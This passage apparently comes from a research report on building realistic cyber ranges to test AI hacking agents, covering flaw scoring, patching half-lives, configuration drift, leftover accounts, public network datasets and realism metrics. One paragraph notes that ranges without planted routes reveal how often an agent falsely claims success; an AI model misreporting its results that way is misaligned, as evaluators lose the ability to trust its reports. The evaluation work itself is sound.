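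Lin and colleagues also had to decide how to score each finding. They added points for technical difficulty to points for severity, which ranged from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one. The professional with the highest total would have come fourth if only severity had counted. Any other weighting would be equally open to dispute, whereas everyone on a planted route faces the same steps.

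The AI Cyber Challenge avoided part of this problem. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on a system for repairing software, notes that the contest also gave points for discovering and repairing unplanned flaws. The seven finalists found 25 unplanned flaws and repaired 12. It is easy to check whether a given input crashes a program, whether or not the flaw was planted. A range can similarly score the outcome, such as whether the agent can read a protected file, instead of the route the agent took. However, an agent that gets most of the way would then score nothing.

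Planting weaknesses can also introduce unplanned ones. LAVA sometimes did this, and the tools under test found some of the extra flaws. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues removed those flaws and reran the tests. An evaluator who repairs a range partway through should also rerun the earlier tests, because otherwise later agents face a harder network than earlier ones.

It would help to know how many unplanned weaknesses a range has. One way to estimate this is to compare two independent searches. If the first search finds 10 weaknesses, the second finds 8, and 4 are in both, the second search found 40% of what the first one did. Its 8 findings are then perhaps 40% of the total, which would be 20.

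In the LAVA results, estimating the total number of flaws from the overlap between two tools' findings gave a figure about ten times too low. One tool found 16 planted flaws and the other found 27, with two in common, which gives an estimate of 216. The true number was 2,265. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but most of these were practically out of reach for both tools. Without planting, nobody would have known that the estimate was wrong.

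Evaluators can use planted and natural weaknesses together by planting routes in some ranges and none in others, without telling the agent which is which. The AI Cyber Challenge did this, leaving eight of its 48 scored tasks without planted flaws. On a network, the ranges without a planted route would show how often an agent falsely claims success and whether it finds a way in that the builders missed.

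## How should a range reflect patching, configuration drift and staff turnover?

A range for measuring AI agents should contain the leftovers of several years of administration, and the evaluator should save a copy so that every agent is tested on the same network. Builders often save a copy of a network whose machines were all installed within a few weeks, so nothing on it is older than the project. Dobson and colleagues include versions and patching in their checklist, but treat both as settings that planners choose before the exercise.

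A working network keeps changing. An intruder who gets into a surveyors' office network in its tenth year might find a mail server that needs a restart to finish installing an update, a firewall exception for a supplier whose contract ended three years ago, a retired surveyor's account, and a backup account that still has the password a previous administrator chose. Nobody planned any of this, so a builder who wants it in a range has to plant it or imitate the process that produces it.

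### Patching as a half-life

The simplest model of patching gives each flaw a half-life, the time in which an organisation patches half of the machines that still have it. If the half-life is h days, the share of machines still open after t days is

0.5^(t / h)

If a vulnerability has a half-life of 30 days, 50% of affected machines are still vulnerable after 30 days, 25% after 60 and 12.5% after 90. In an organisation with 200 affected machines, that leaves 25 vulnerable after 90 days.

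The mean exposure is h divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), or about 43 days here. It is longer than the half-life because a few machines stay unpatched for a very long time. Multiplying the mean exposure by the rate at which new flaws appear gives the number open at any moment. If each machine acquires ten new flaws a month, about 14 are open at once, so a range with fully patched machines would be unusually secure.

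### What remediation studies measure

*Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 5*, a 2020 report by the security research firm Cyentia, covers more than nine million active machines at nearly 450 organisations. The half-life of a flaw, meaning the time taken to fix half of those found, was 36 days for Windows systems and 369 for network appliances such as routers. If ten new flaws appeared each month, a 36-day half-life would leave about 17 open at any time, compared with 14 for a 30-day half-life.

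However, no single half-life fits the whole period. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow*, a summary of the same research series, reports that about 15% of flaws on Microsoft systems were still open after a year. With a constant half-life of 36 days, less than 0.1% would have been.

More recent figures show the same slowdown. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* analyses more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Each record is one flaw on one machine, and every flaw is on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used. The table covers November 2024 to October 2025, with days counted from when CISA listed the flaw. The last column gives the half-life that would produce each fall.

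| Period | Open at the start | Open at the end | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 7 to day 28 | 68.1% | 35.0% | 22 days |
| Day 28 to day 91 | 35.0% | 20.6% | 82 days |
| Day 91 to day 182 | 20.6% | 13.4% | 147 days |
| Day 182 to day 364 | 13.4% | 9.0% | 317 days |

At these rates, 41 of 200 machines would still have a flaw after three months and 18 after a year, whereas the 30-day model would leave none. The area under the curve gives a mean exposure of about 68 days per machine in the first year alone. If ten new flaws appeared each month, each machine would therefore have at least 23 open on average.

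That is probably still too low for ordinary flaws, because organisations prioritise the flaws on CISA's list. Cyentia found that large organisations in particular put off fixing flaws without known exploits, often for hundreds of days. In its data, flaws with the lowest severity scores were closed fastest and those with the maximum score were among the slowest, so a builder shouldn't assume that organisations fix the most severe flaws first.

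Published averages can make patching look faster than it is. The median time from detection to closure in Qualys' latest cycle was 9 days, but that excludes flaws that nobody closed. CyberScoop reports Verizon's figures for more than 13,000 whole organisations, which fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. Their median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

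Qualys, which sells automated patching, argues that manual patching has reached its limit. In the company's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) writes that Verizon also suggests there may be a "speed of light" limiting processes that depend on human approval. The evidence is that 58% to 63% of flaws were still open a week after detection in each of four yearly cycles. Whatever the cause, a figure this stable is a convenient setting for the share of flaws a range leaves open after a week.

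### Late machines and patch days

Networks with the same average of 14 open flaws per machine can be very different. If the builder uses the 30-day half-life to decide separately whether each flaw on each machine is open, nearly every machine will have between 7 and 22 open flaws. If the builder instead draws a last-update date for each machine and leaves open every flaw published since, the average is still 14, but half the machines have ten or fewer and 25 of the 200 have 30 or more. An intruder who can choose which machine to attack would find the second network much easier to attack.

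In real networks, fixes also take longer on some kinds of machine than others. Cyentia's *2024 State of Exposure Management* reports that servers took an average of 275 days to fix and workstations 71. In Qualys' data, the median for staff computers was usually under 14 days, whereas a flaw in Cisco's network software had a median of 232 days. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a common programming framework, the median was 49 days but the average was 266, because some systems took much longer to fix. Qualys attributes such delays to forgotten servers, remote laptops and systems that nobody clearly owns.

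Missing patches sometimes cluster across a whole department. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) tested 283 workstations in one part of the department and found that 281 lacked current security patches for Adobe Acrobat. In another part, an antivirus update had reached nine of 13 servers. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) examined 132 delayed patching tasks in eight healthcare teams and found technical, human and organisational causes. A range builder could therefore draw an overall patching pace for the organisation, adjust it for each kind of machine, draw a patch date for each machine, and choose one or two products that everyone neglects.

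The overall pace should also vary between ranges. Cyentia found that pace differed greatly between individual organisations but little between small, medium and large ones, so a 20-machine office may be as quick or as slow as a bank.

Organisations also tend to install patches in batches. Omelchenko (2026), in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, argues that a mean delay hides the installation schedule. In his invented examples, every organisation takes 30 days on average to install a patch. Compared with continuous installation, installing patches every two months reduced the attacker pressure that an organisation could withstand by about 17%, and installing them monthly reduced it by about 5%.

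The number of open flaws in a range's saved copy depends on when in the update cycle the copy was made. Suppose the surveyors install all their updates on one evening every 60 days, so that a new flaw waits 30 days on average for a fix. If ten new flaws appear each month, a copy made the morning after an update would have no open flaws, while one made the afternoon before the next update would have 20 on every machine. An evaluator should therefore report when the copied machines were next due for an update. The range should apply a separate delay to urgent fixes, since many organisations install them outside the normal schedule.

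### Measuring drift against a written standard

Configuration drift is the gradual departure of machines from their intended settings. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting drift with AI agents, lists manual hotfixes, emergency changes and automated scaling, which adds or removes computing capacity as demand changes, as causes. Faults can also give a machine the wrong settings from the start.

Measuring drift requires a written standard. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, and DISA, the US military's IT agency, publish guides in which each rule gives the right value for one setting. According to *Hardening with Scapolite* (2022), some guides have more than 350 rules. A scanner reports the share of rules that a machine follows, and CIS's *Avoid Configuration Drift Through Effective Monitoring* recommends repeating the scan and watching this score. If it falls from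 95% to 90% in six months on a 350-rule guide, the machine has lost a net 17 or 18 correct settings, or about three a month. The loss is net because corrections during the period cancel out some of the new mistakes.

Most published compliance scores describe a single point in time. For fiscal 2020, DHS OIG tested 675 workstations and 53 servers against DISA's guides and found 70%, 70%, 93% and 57% compliance in four parts of the department. On a 350-rule guide, 70% compliance would mean 105 wrong settings on an average machine. The department's security programme has probably improved since then, because DHS OIG rated it effective for fiscal 2023.

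Some of the settings behind a low score may have been wrong from the start rather than drifted. HSToday's *Summary of Selected DHS Components That Did Not Consistently Restrict Access* describes three US agencies that left out required settings and updates because they feared disrupting operations. A range builder could reproduce both cases by starting some machines with wrong settings and having others acquire them later.

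Weaknesses that auditors have already pointed out can also last for years. *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), from the US energy department's inspector general, reports that the department had closed 19 of 63 earlier recommendations. If it closed the same share of open recommendations every year, half of them would still be open after almost two years.

Evidence on how often settings change is thinner. *Demo* (2026), a paper on a program that grades changes to cloud systems by risk, cites industry data that two thirds of organisations see measurable drift every week. The program removed 73% of alerts while keeping 94% of security coverage, so most of the changes in the test were probably harmless. A faithful range would therefore have many harmless deviations for every one an attacker could use.

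*Configuration Drift Is a Growing Cybersecurity Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports data from more than 50 working environments, collected by Reach Security, which sells drift monitoring. Firewalls produced 47% of the drift alerts and nearly 88% of the serious findings, and drift rose around patch cycles, holidays and the end of the month. In an accompanying survey, 250 security staff said their organisations took an average of 8.3 days to fix a problem after finding it. If a firewall acquired one problem a week and someone noticed each immediately, about 1.2 would be open on average. Problems that nobody notices last much longer. The figures don't include the number of settings that change per machine per month, which a range builder would need to imitate drift directly.

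### People who leave

The three agencies that HSToday describes did not consistently remove access when staff left or changed jobs. The summary gives no rate, but a builder can estimate the number of leftover accounts by multiplying four quantities:

staff × yearly turnover × share of accounts missed × average years until someone removes them

Suppose 100 of an organisation's 500 employees leave each year and the administrators miss 5% of the leavers' accounts. Five leftover accounts then appear each year. If a yearly clean-up removes them all, there are 2.5 on average, but without clean-ups there are 50 after ten years. At the same rates, the surveyors, who have 13 staff, would gain one leftover account about every eight years.

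Leftover access is harder to spot when an employee changes jobs than when they leave. If Ben joined the Project Leads group for a project that ended two years ago and was never removed, he still has a route to Domain Admins. A search for inactive accounts won't find his account because he uses it every day.

Shared passwords also stay in use after people who know them leave. If four people know the backup password and each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that at least one has left after three years is 93%, so a former employee probably knows the password unless someone has changed it. HSToday also reports that the three agencies had not adequately secured their service accounts.

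Leftover accounts also need a believable history. The retired surveyor's last sign-in and last email should date from around her departure, and someone else should have taken over her projects. A recently created account with no mailbox would look like a trap.

### Four ways to age a range

| Method | What the agent finds | Main cost | Same network for every agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling each machine's age | Old versions and missing patches, with little history behind them | A script and an archive of old updates | Yes, from a saved copy |
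| Replaying months of administration | Old rights and exceptions, with records that explain them | Writing the events and making them run in order | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Leaving the range running | Unplanned faults of a network with few real users | Months of waiting and upkeep | Yes, but nobody could build it again |
| Changing it during the test | Sign-ins, updates and staff changes while it works | A schedule of events and more runs | Only in part |

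Sampling is the cheapest method and works well for patches. It works less well for permissions, for example in directories that scripts fill at random.

In a replay, the builder installs software from two years ago and then runs each month's events, such as updates arriving, an employee joining or someone opening a port for a supplier. This takes more work, partly because the builder has to record every version and setting and move the machines' clocks together, since sign-in systems and certificates depend on the date. *Taming the Drift* (2026), a paper on repairing the files that define containers, reports that 38% of the examples in an earlier collection of failed software builds could not be rerun because the collection lacked build settings and platform details.

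Leaving the range running so that it ages on its own requires little design. Twenty virtual machines running for six months use about 88,000 machine-hours, or about $4,400 at an assumed five cents an hour. But the network won't age like a real office's, because it has no staff who resign or postpone restarts to finish their work. Its old machines also stay in place, while real organisations retire theirs. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks threats on the internet, found that sharp drops in the number of vulnerable systems online came from organisations retiring old machines, not from faster patching. A running range also needs a connection to download updates, which weakens its isolation.

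Changing a range during a test matters less for patches than for sign-ins. If unpatched flaws have a 30-day half-life, the chance that someone patches a given flaw during a median run on Zero Energy is about 1.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) and about 4% for GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours). Sign-ins change much faster. For example, the route through Dilip's session on the file server might be open for only an hour. A builder who can include only one kind of change during the test should probably choose sessions.

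### Repeating the same test

A changing range makes agents harder to compare because they may encounter it in different states. For example, one agent may arrive just after an administrator signs out. Giving every agent the same schedule of changes helps, but a slower agent still encounters more of them. Evaluators could therefore compare models on a saved copy of the range that stays fixed, and run a separate test with changes to see how well each model handles them.

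One saved copy captures only one day. An evaluator could save three, such as just before a patch day, just after it and midway between patch days, and run every model on each. With ten runs on each copy, each model would need 30 runs instead of ten. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run on Zero Energy, that would raise the total from about $1,700 to $5,000.

Rebuilding a range from its recipe doesn't guarantee the same test either. CIS's *Visualize Change with an Out-of-the-Box Configuration Report* explains that CIS updates its ready-made machine images every month, so a recipe that uses the latest image would produce a more secure network in June than in May. To repeat a test, evaluators need to save the machines or specify exact versions.

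A range can become easier even if its software never changes, because researchers keep publishing flaws in that software and later models may learn about them in training. If a model beats the range in 2027 after its predecessor failed in 2026, it may be more skilled or may only know about more of the flaws. Rerunning the predecessor would not show which, since its training ended before those flaws became public. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator could give both models the same list of new flaws, or update the range and run both on the new version.

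## Where can data about real enterprise networks come from?

Range builders can find published figures on many individual features of real networks, such as how quickly organisations patch their machines, but no public source seems to describe one company's whole network. Builders therefore have to combine figures from different organisations and years, and each source leaves out some machines or some kinds of organisation.

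An internet-wide scan would find only two of the surveyors' 20 machines, the web and mail servers. The maker of the firm's endpoint protection would see only the machines where Dilip had installed the software. A breach report would include the firm only if someone broke in, the firm noticed, and the news reached one of the report's contributors.

### Logs from a real laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has released some of the most useful records of a real network. Its *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events* (2015) covers 58 consecutive days of sign-ins, program starts and stops, network connections and lookups of machine names. It has about 1.6 billion events from 12,425 users and 17,684 computers. *Unified Host and Network Data Set* (Turcotte, Kent and Hash, 2017) describes a second release covering about 90 days.

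These logs are a good baseline for the amount and rhythm of ordinary activity. The 2015 set has 1.4 computers per user, close to the surveyors' 1.5 (20 machines for 13 staff). It averages about 1,600 events per computer per day, which would be about 32,000 a day in a 20-machine office. The later set shows the rhythm of a five-day working week. Turcotte and colleagues point out that computers regularly renew their credentials without any action by a user, so a range needs this background activity as well as simulated staff.

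The laboratory replaced the names of users and computers with codes. It used the same code for the same user or computer throughout each set, so a builder can follow one person from machine to machine. But some of the changes remove details that a builder would want:

- The 2017 set leaves out version numbers. For example, flashplayerplugin_20_0_0_286.exe becomes flashplayerplugin_VERSION.exe, and the laboratory then disguises most program names too. The set therefore can't calibrate software versions.
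- Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Unified Host and Network Dataset* explains that it merged the Active Directory servers, and likewise the email servers, so a builder can't count them.
- The 2015 set includes failed sign-ins only for users who also signed in successfully at some point. It can't show how often someone tries an account that no longer works.

Both sets also have gaps. A configuration error limited the 2015 network connections to the first 29 days, according to *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cybersecurity Events*, an entry in the online catalogue of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE. *CyberGFM* (2026), a paper on detecting intruders, uses only the first 14 days because earlier researchers had found problems in the later logs. In the 2017 set, about 70% of the connection records show traffic in only one direction, mainly because many routers were set up to record only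 one direction. Security scanners also tried addresses where no machine existed, so counting every address in the records would overstate the size of the network.

Some of the activity in these logs may also be malicious. The 2015 set labels 749 sign-ins by a team of authorised attackers, but it may contain other signs of intrusion that nobody has checked.

The biggest limitation of the 2015 Los Alamos data is its age. Los Alamos collected it before Microsoft released Windows 10, and long before most companies moved their email and documents to the cloud. The working week has probably changed less than the software, so the daily rhythm is safer to copy than the mix of network traffic. Even the rhythm may be out of date, because far more people now work from home.

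### OpTC is itself a test network

DARPA released a much larger dataset called OpTC (Operationally Transparent Cyber). Anjum, Iqbal and Hamelin (2021), in *Analyzing the Usefulness of the DARPA OpTC Dataset in Cyber Threat Detection*, count 17.4 billion events from a testbed of 1,000 Windows 10 machines, which the project built to see whether its monitoring tools could work at that scale. They also refer to this testbed as "an enterprise network". Fraunhofer FKIE's *OpTC* lists the normal activity as synthetic and reports that the data covers only 500 of the machines.

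The staff activity in OpTC is simulated, so a close match between a range and OpTC would show that two teams simulated staff in similar ways, not that either simulation resembles a real office. OpTC is still useful for testing whether a detector can find attacks, because its builders documented the attacks it contains.

OpTC also has errors. *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC* (Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud, 2025) found that 40% of the processes (running programs) in its logs had at least one faulty event, often because the log attributed an action to the wrong process. After a month of computing, the researchers' corrections had reduced the share to 28%. They found no documentation of the normal activity. They also found that the official account of the attacks omits several machines that connected to the attackers' server.

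The corrections hardly changed the results of three intrusion detectors, but the choice of labels did. On one machine, a detector's F1 score was 0.52 with another team's labels for the malicious events and 0.24 with Majorczyk and colleagues' own.

Event counts can also be misleading. Even averaged over all 1,000 machines and nine days, OpTC has about 1.9 million events per machine per day, more than 1,000 times the Los Alamos figure. The OpTC sensors recorded actions such as opening files and creating threads, which are not in the Los Alamos logs. A builder who wants to match an event count has to collect the same kinds of event.

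Many other public data sets come from simulated networks. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calls its ACME data sets realistic, but generated them in simulated Windows business networks. *Introducing a Comprehensive, Continuous, and Collaborative Survey of Intrusion Detection Datasets* (Bönninghausen, Uetz and Henze, 2024) identified 126 data sets for enterprise networks and found that 23 lacked adequate documentation. Many papers describe their simulated normal activity in only a few sentences, so its realism is almost impossible to judge.

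### Alerts from customers of security companies

Some companies have released data from their customers' security teams. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) presents GUIDE, a dataset of 1.6 million alerts from 6,100 organisations in one region over two weeks. The alerts are grouped into a million incidents, and the customers' analysts labelled each incident as a real attack, a false alarm or a correct detection of something harmless.

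In a sample of about 46,000 incidents from that region, 14% were real attacks, 34% were false alarms and 52% were harmless activity. A builder could use these shares to set the mix of incidents that a range's defenders sort through. The shares are approximate, because the sample included a limited number of incidents of each type and analysts disagree about what counts as harmless.

GUIDE averages about 19 alerts per organisation per day, while the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had at least 24,000. Part of the difference is that GUIDE includes only incidents that an analyst labelled, whereas the centre's figure counts raw network alerts. We can also learn little from GUIDE about organisations like the surveyors' office, which has no security analysts to label incidents.

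A smaller company, WitFoo, has published 114 million events recorded at five organisations in July and August 2024. They come from 158 security products by more than 70 makers, so the set doesn't depend on one maker's products. WitFoo labels 99.3% of the events benign, which means only that they matched none of its 261 detection rules and weren't part of a confirmed incident. Oddly, all but one of the 10,442 incidents are classed as data theft, so the set is a better guide to ordinary events than to attacks.

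| Data set | Source | Size | Period | Anonymisation | Main flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2015 | Real network | 17,684 computers, 1.6 billion events | 58 days, dates withheld | Codes for users, computers and programs | Network connections for only 29 days |
| Los Alamos, 2017 | Real network | About 17,500 computers, 5.5 billion events | About 90 days | Codes, with some servers merged | Many connections recorded in one direction |
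| OpTC | Testbed with synthetic activity | 1,000 machines (data for 500), 17.4 billion events | 6 to 9 days in September 2019, depending on the account | Names left in | Errors in 40% of processes, normal activity undocumented |
| GUIDE | Real organisations | 6,100 organisations, 1.6 million alerts | Two weeks | Identifiers disguised | Only incidents that analysts labelled |
| WitFoo | Real organisations | 5 organisations, 114 million events | July–August 2024 | About 302,000 names, addresses and other identifiers replaced | Labels depend on WitFoo's own rules |

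### Scans and company reports

An internet-wide scan tries to connect to every public address on chosen ports and records how each machine replies. ZMap, a scanning program released in 2013, could check one port across the whole public IPv4 address space in under 45 minutes. Scans can show which web and mail servers organisations expose, and often which software versions those servers run. They cover nearly all machines that answer, which no other source in this section does.

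But a scan stops at the firewall, so it would miss 18 of the surveyors' 20 machines and all of their accounts and files. It also doesn't always show who owns an address, especially when many companies rent servers from the same cloud provider. Some Linux suppliers fix flaws without changing the version number that the server reports, so a patched server can look vulnerable in a scan.

Reports by security companies contain data from inside enterprise networks, and most of the figures on directories, software and patching in the earlier sections come from them. Their samples are large, but they cover customers or people who chose to run a free tool. These organisations may be more careful than others, or may have bought help because they were struggling, so the bias could run in either direction. The data also leave out machines where nobody installed the company's software, and these forgotten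 machines may be the weakest.

Averages also leave out how weaknesses combine. Suppose reports show that 10% of machines lack an important patch and 10% have an administrator signed in. A 20-machine office would then have two of each. Suppose also that an intruder needs a machine with both. If the two weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that at least one machine has both is about 19%. If administrators spend their time on the unpatched machines, it could be close to 100%. The averages are the same in both cases, so a builder can't tell from them how often the two weaknesses should occur on the same machine.

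### Breaches and penetration tests

Breach reports are the best evidence of how intruders get in. Verizon's 2026 report uses data from almost 100 contributors and covers more than 31,000 security incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, in 145 countries. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), reports that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time. It also says that the data is from 2025 and predates the latest AI models, which may be changing how attackers work.

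A builder can use figures from breach reports to decide which kinds of entry route to include, but not to estimate how common each weakness is. Suppose 90% of networks have weakness A, which attackers exploit in 1% of them each year, and 10% have weakness B, which attackers exploit in 20% of them. Each year, 0.9% of all networks would suffer a breach through A and 2% through B. B would account for about 69% of these breaches, although A is nine times as common. Breach reports also exclude organisations that kept intruders out and those that never noticed them.

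Penetration tests, in which professionals attack an organisation with its permission, examine networks whether or not criminals have broken into them. This makes them a better source on naturally occurring weaknesses than data from criminal intrusions. However, the client chooses which systems to include and usually keeps the results private. A test also lasts only a few days or weeks, so the network may have more weaknesses than the test finds.

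The university test by Lin and colleagues is a rare public example and shows how a test's rules affect its findings. Professional testers normally favour weaknesses that are easy to exploit, but testers in this study earned extra points for technically difficult ones. A builder who copied the findings might therefore include too many difficult weaknesses. The university also required monthly vulnerability scans and firewalls on individual machines, so weaknesses may be less common there than in an organisation without such rules.

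### An organisation's own records

An organisation that wants a range resembling its own network can start from its asset inventory, the list of its machines and software. It can use the inventory to calibrate the range's size, machine roles and software versions. Of the sources in this section, only the inventory describes the organisation's own network by definition. It contains little information about user activity or the contents of files.

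Inventories also go out of date. Dilip's list might still include a laptop that the retired surveyor never returned, and leave out a wireless router that someone brought from home. Comparing the list with a scan from inside the office would find both errors. Matching a scan to an inventory can be hard in a large organisation, because addresses move between machines. Turcotte and colleagues had to combine two kinds of network log to work out which machine had which address at a given time, and some addresses never matched a name.

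Some organisations also have a staging system, like the one where AISI searched for misconfigurations. It can be an excellent source of information on settings and defences, but it usually has few users and little real data.

### Why organisations share so little, and what might help

Publishing data puts the organisation at risk and mostly benefits other people. Logs can reveal what employees do all day, and a list of unpatched machines would help an attacker. Turcotte and colleagues add that many organisations don't collect enough detailed data and have little motivation to overcome these obstacles. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) describes a "culture of secrecy" in which details are often left out even after a breach.

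The problem is worse for range builders than for most researchers because they need data about permissions, stored passwords and firewall exceptions, which are the details an intruder would want most. Replacing names with codes hides who is involved but leaves the routes through the network visible.

One partial remedy is to publish statistics that range builders can use and keep the records private. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) studied two months of web traffic, about 38 terabytes, from a company with 120,000 machines. It reports that, after filtering, about 20,000 machines contacted 59,000 rarely visited internet domains on an average day. A range whose simulated staff choose from a fixed list of popular websites would have almost no traffic to such domains, so an intruder's unusual destination would be easy to spot.

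Researchers can also work with the people responsible for the network. *On Generating and Labeling Network Traffic with Realistic, Self-Propagating Malware* (2021) describes anonymised logs from the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech, whose security departments oversaw the collection. Alternatively, insiders can make judgements that outsiders can't. For *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026), expert reviewers with full access to the original GUIDE data chose the 20 most urgent incidents at each of 499 organisations. The public received only the rankings and disguised identifiers.

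The most promising option for range builders is to have an organisation compare the range with its own network internally. The builder would send a program that measures both networks in the same way, and the organisation would return only the differences. WitFoo already gives its customers an open-source tool for making anonymised data sets from their own records, so organisations may be willing to run this kind of software.

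Reporting only the difference between a firm's network and a range can still reveal too much. If a public range leaves 20% of its machines unpatched and a firm reports that its own share is 15 percentage points higher, anyone can work out that the firm's share is 35%. Publishing only the average of 20 firms' results would hide each firm's figure, but it would also hide how much firms differ, which a builder needs to know when making several ranges.

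### Baselines for testing AI agents

The datasets released in 2025 and 2026 mostly serve defenders, and none seems to offer a baseline made for ranges that test attacking agents. WitFoo suggests using its data to train AI defenders in simulations, and the new GUIDE rankings test how well a program prioritises incidents. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tests whether language models can investigate attacks, partly with 26 scenarios from OpTC. Ten of these contain no attack, so they show how often a model raises false alarms on synthetic normal activity, though it might raise more in a real office.

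Lin and colleagues avoided the need for a baseline by testing agents on a university's working network. This gave them real machines and vulnerabilities, but a researcher had to watch the agents at all times and be ready to stop them, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. Other organisations might reasonably refuse to host such a test. Nobody could repeat it under the same conditions, because the university patched the vulnerabilities that the participants found.

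Better documentation would help and would take little effort. Majorczyk and colleagues ask people who publish data sets to include the full network configuration, the firewall rules, and a description and evaluation of how they generated normal activity. If range builders published the same details, evaluators could at least compare ranges with one another while they wait for better data on real networks.

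The table gives the best available source for each fidelity dimension. How to turn such comparisons into a score is a separate question.

| Fidelity dimension | Best available source | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Size and layout | The organisation's own inventory, or the university network of Lin and colleagues | Few public figures for small offices |
| Software versions | The organisation's own inventory, or StatCounter and Kaspersky for Windows | Other products need separate sources |
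| Accounts and permissions | Netwrix for settings, Verizon for routes to top privilege | Averages hide how weaknesses combine |
| Cloud accounts | SpecterOps | Unknown sample size for some figures |
| Number, types and sizes of files | Agrawal and colleagues | One company, more than 20 years ago |
| Accuracy and age of internal documents | None found | – |
| Passwords and keys in code | GitGuardian | Customers may not be typical |
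| Passwords on laptops and in shared folders | None found | – |
| User activity | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Old, and from one unusual employer |
| Alerts that defenders receive | Freitas and Gharib, with Yang and colleagues for raw network alerts | Says little about organisations without analysts |
| Weaknesses that attackers exploit | Verizon | Victims only |
| Share of networks with a route like the planted one | None found | – |
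| Patching | Qualys and Cyentia | Customers of security products |
| Settings that differ from a written standard | DHS OIG | One US government department, fiscal 2020 |
| Settings that change per machine per month | None found | – |
| Accounts left behind by former staff | None found | – |

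## Can the realism of a range be expressed as a number?

The realism of one feature of a range is fairly easy to express as a number if the builder names the real network to compare it with. An overall score is much less useful because it depends on how the scorer weighs software against accounts or user activity, and nobody has a good basis for those weights yet.

Researchers use four methods to express a range's realism as a number. They measure the distance between two distributions, train a classifier to tell range data from real data, run the same experiment in two environments and compare the results, or combine experts' ratings. Every method except combining ratings needs a baseline, and for many fidelity dimensions nobody has published one.

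### Distance between distributions

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of the range's machines in category i and qᵢ is the share in the real network. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two networks have no category in common. It also equals the share of the range's machines that the builder would have to change to get an exact match.

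Suppose range A has 20 machines, of which 50% run the newest generation of some software, 30% the middle one and 20% the oldest. In an imaginary bank, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The distance is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2, or 0.1, so the builder would have to update two machines to match the bank.

Whether 0.1 is a good score depends on the size of the range. The shares in a random sample of 20 of the bank's machines would differ from the bank's by about 0.11 on average, so Range A is about as close to the bank as a random sample of that size. For a range of 1,000 machines, the sampling error would be only about 0.02, so a distance of 0.1 would be a real mismatch.

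Total variation ignores how far apart the categories are, whereas the Wasserstein distance multiplies each share that has to move by the distance it moves. Range A needs 10% of its machines to move two generations, so its Wasserstein distance is 0.2. A range with shares of 50%, 40% and 10% has the same total variation from the bank, but its Wasserstein distance is only 0.1. Another common measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

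Layeghy, Gallagher and Portmann (2021), in *Benchmarking the Benchmark*, used the Wasserstein distance to compare the normal traffic in three widely used testbed data sets with a day of traffic from an Australian internet provider and a day from a faculty of the University of Queensland. They compared nine features, such as connection duration and packet size. Averaged over all nine, the two real networks were close to each other and the three testbeds were much farther from both.

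The distance between the two real networks is the most useful result because the other distances can be compared with it. If a testbed were no farther from the university than the internet provider is, it would be hard to call the testbed unrealistic. The real networks may look a little more alike than they are, though, because the researchers first removed traffic that an anomaly detector had flagged and that network administrators had helped them check.

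Without such a scale, it is hard to say what distance is small enough. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.38 between its synthetic traffic and CIC-IDS2017, the data set it imitates. It concludes that the two are distinguishable but that the synthetic traffic is good enough to train a program to separate attacks from normal traffic. That may be right, but CIC-IDS2017 is one of the three testbeds that Layeghy and colleagues found to be unlike real networks, so even a distance of zero wouldn't have shown that the synthetic traffic was realistic.

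### The same range compared with a bank and a hospital

Suppose range B has the opposite mix from range A, with 20% of its machines on the newest software and 50% on the oldest. The table compares both ranges with the bank and with a hospital, whose figures are also invented.

| Network | Newest | Middle | Oldest | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range A | 50% | 30% | 20% | – | 0.3 |
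| Range B | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.3 | – |
| Bank | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hospital | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average of bank and hospital | 40% | 25% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.2 |

Range A is a quarter as far from the bank as range B but four times as far from the hospital, so which range is more faithful depends on the reference population.

Averaging the two organisations doesn't solve the problem. A range that matched the average would have a perfect score of 0 against it but would be 0.25 away from both the bank and the hospital. An evaluator who cares about both would do better to build two ranges.

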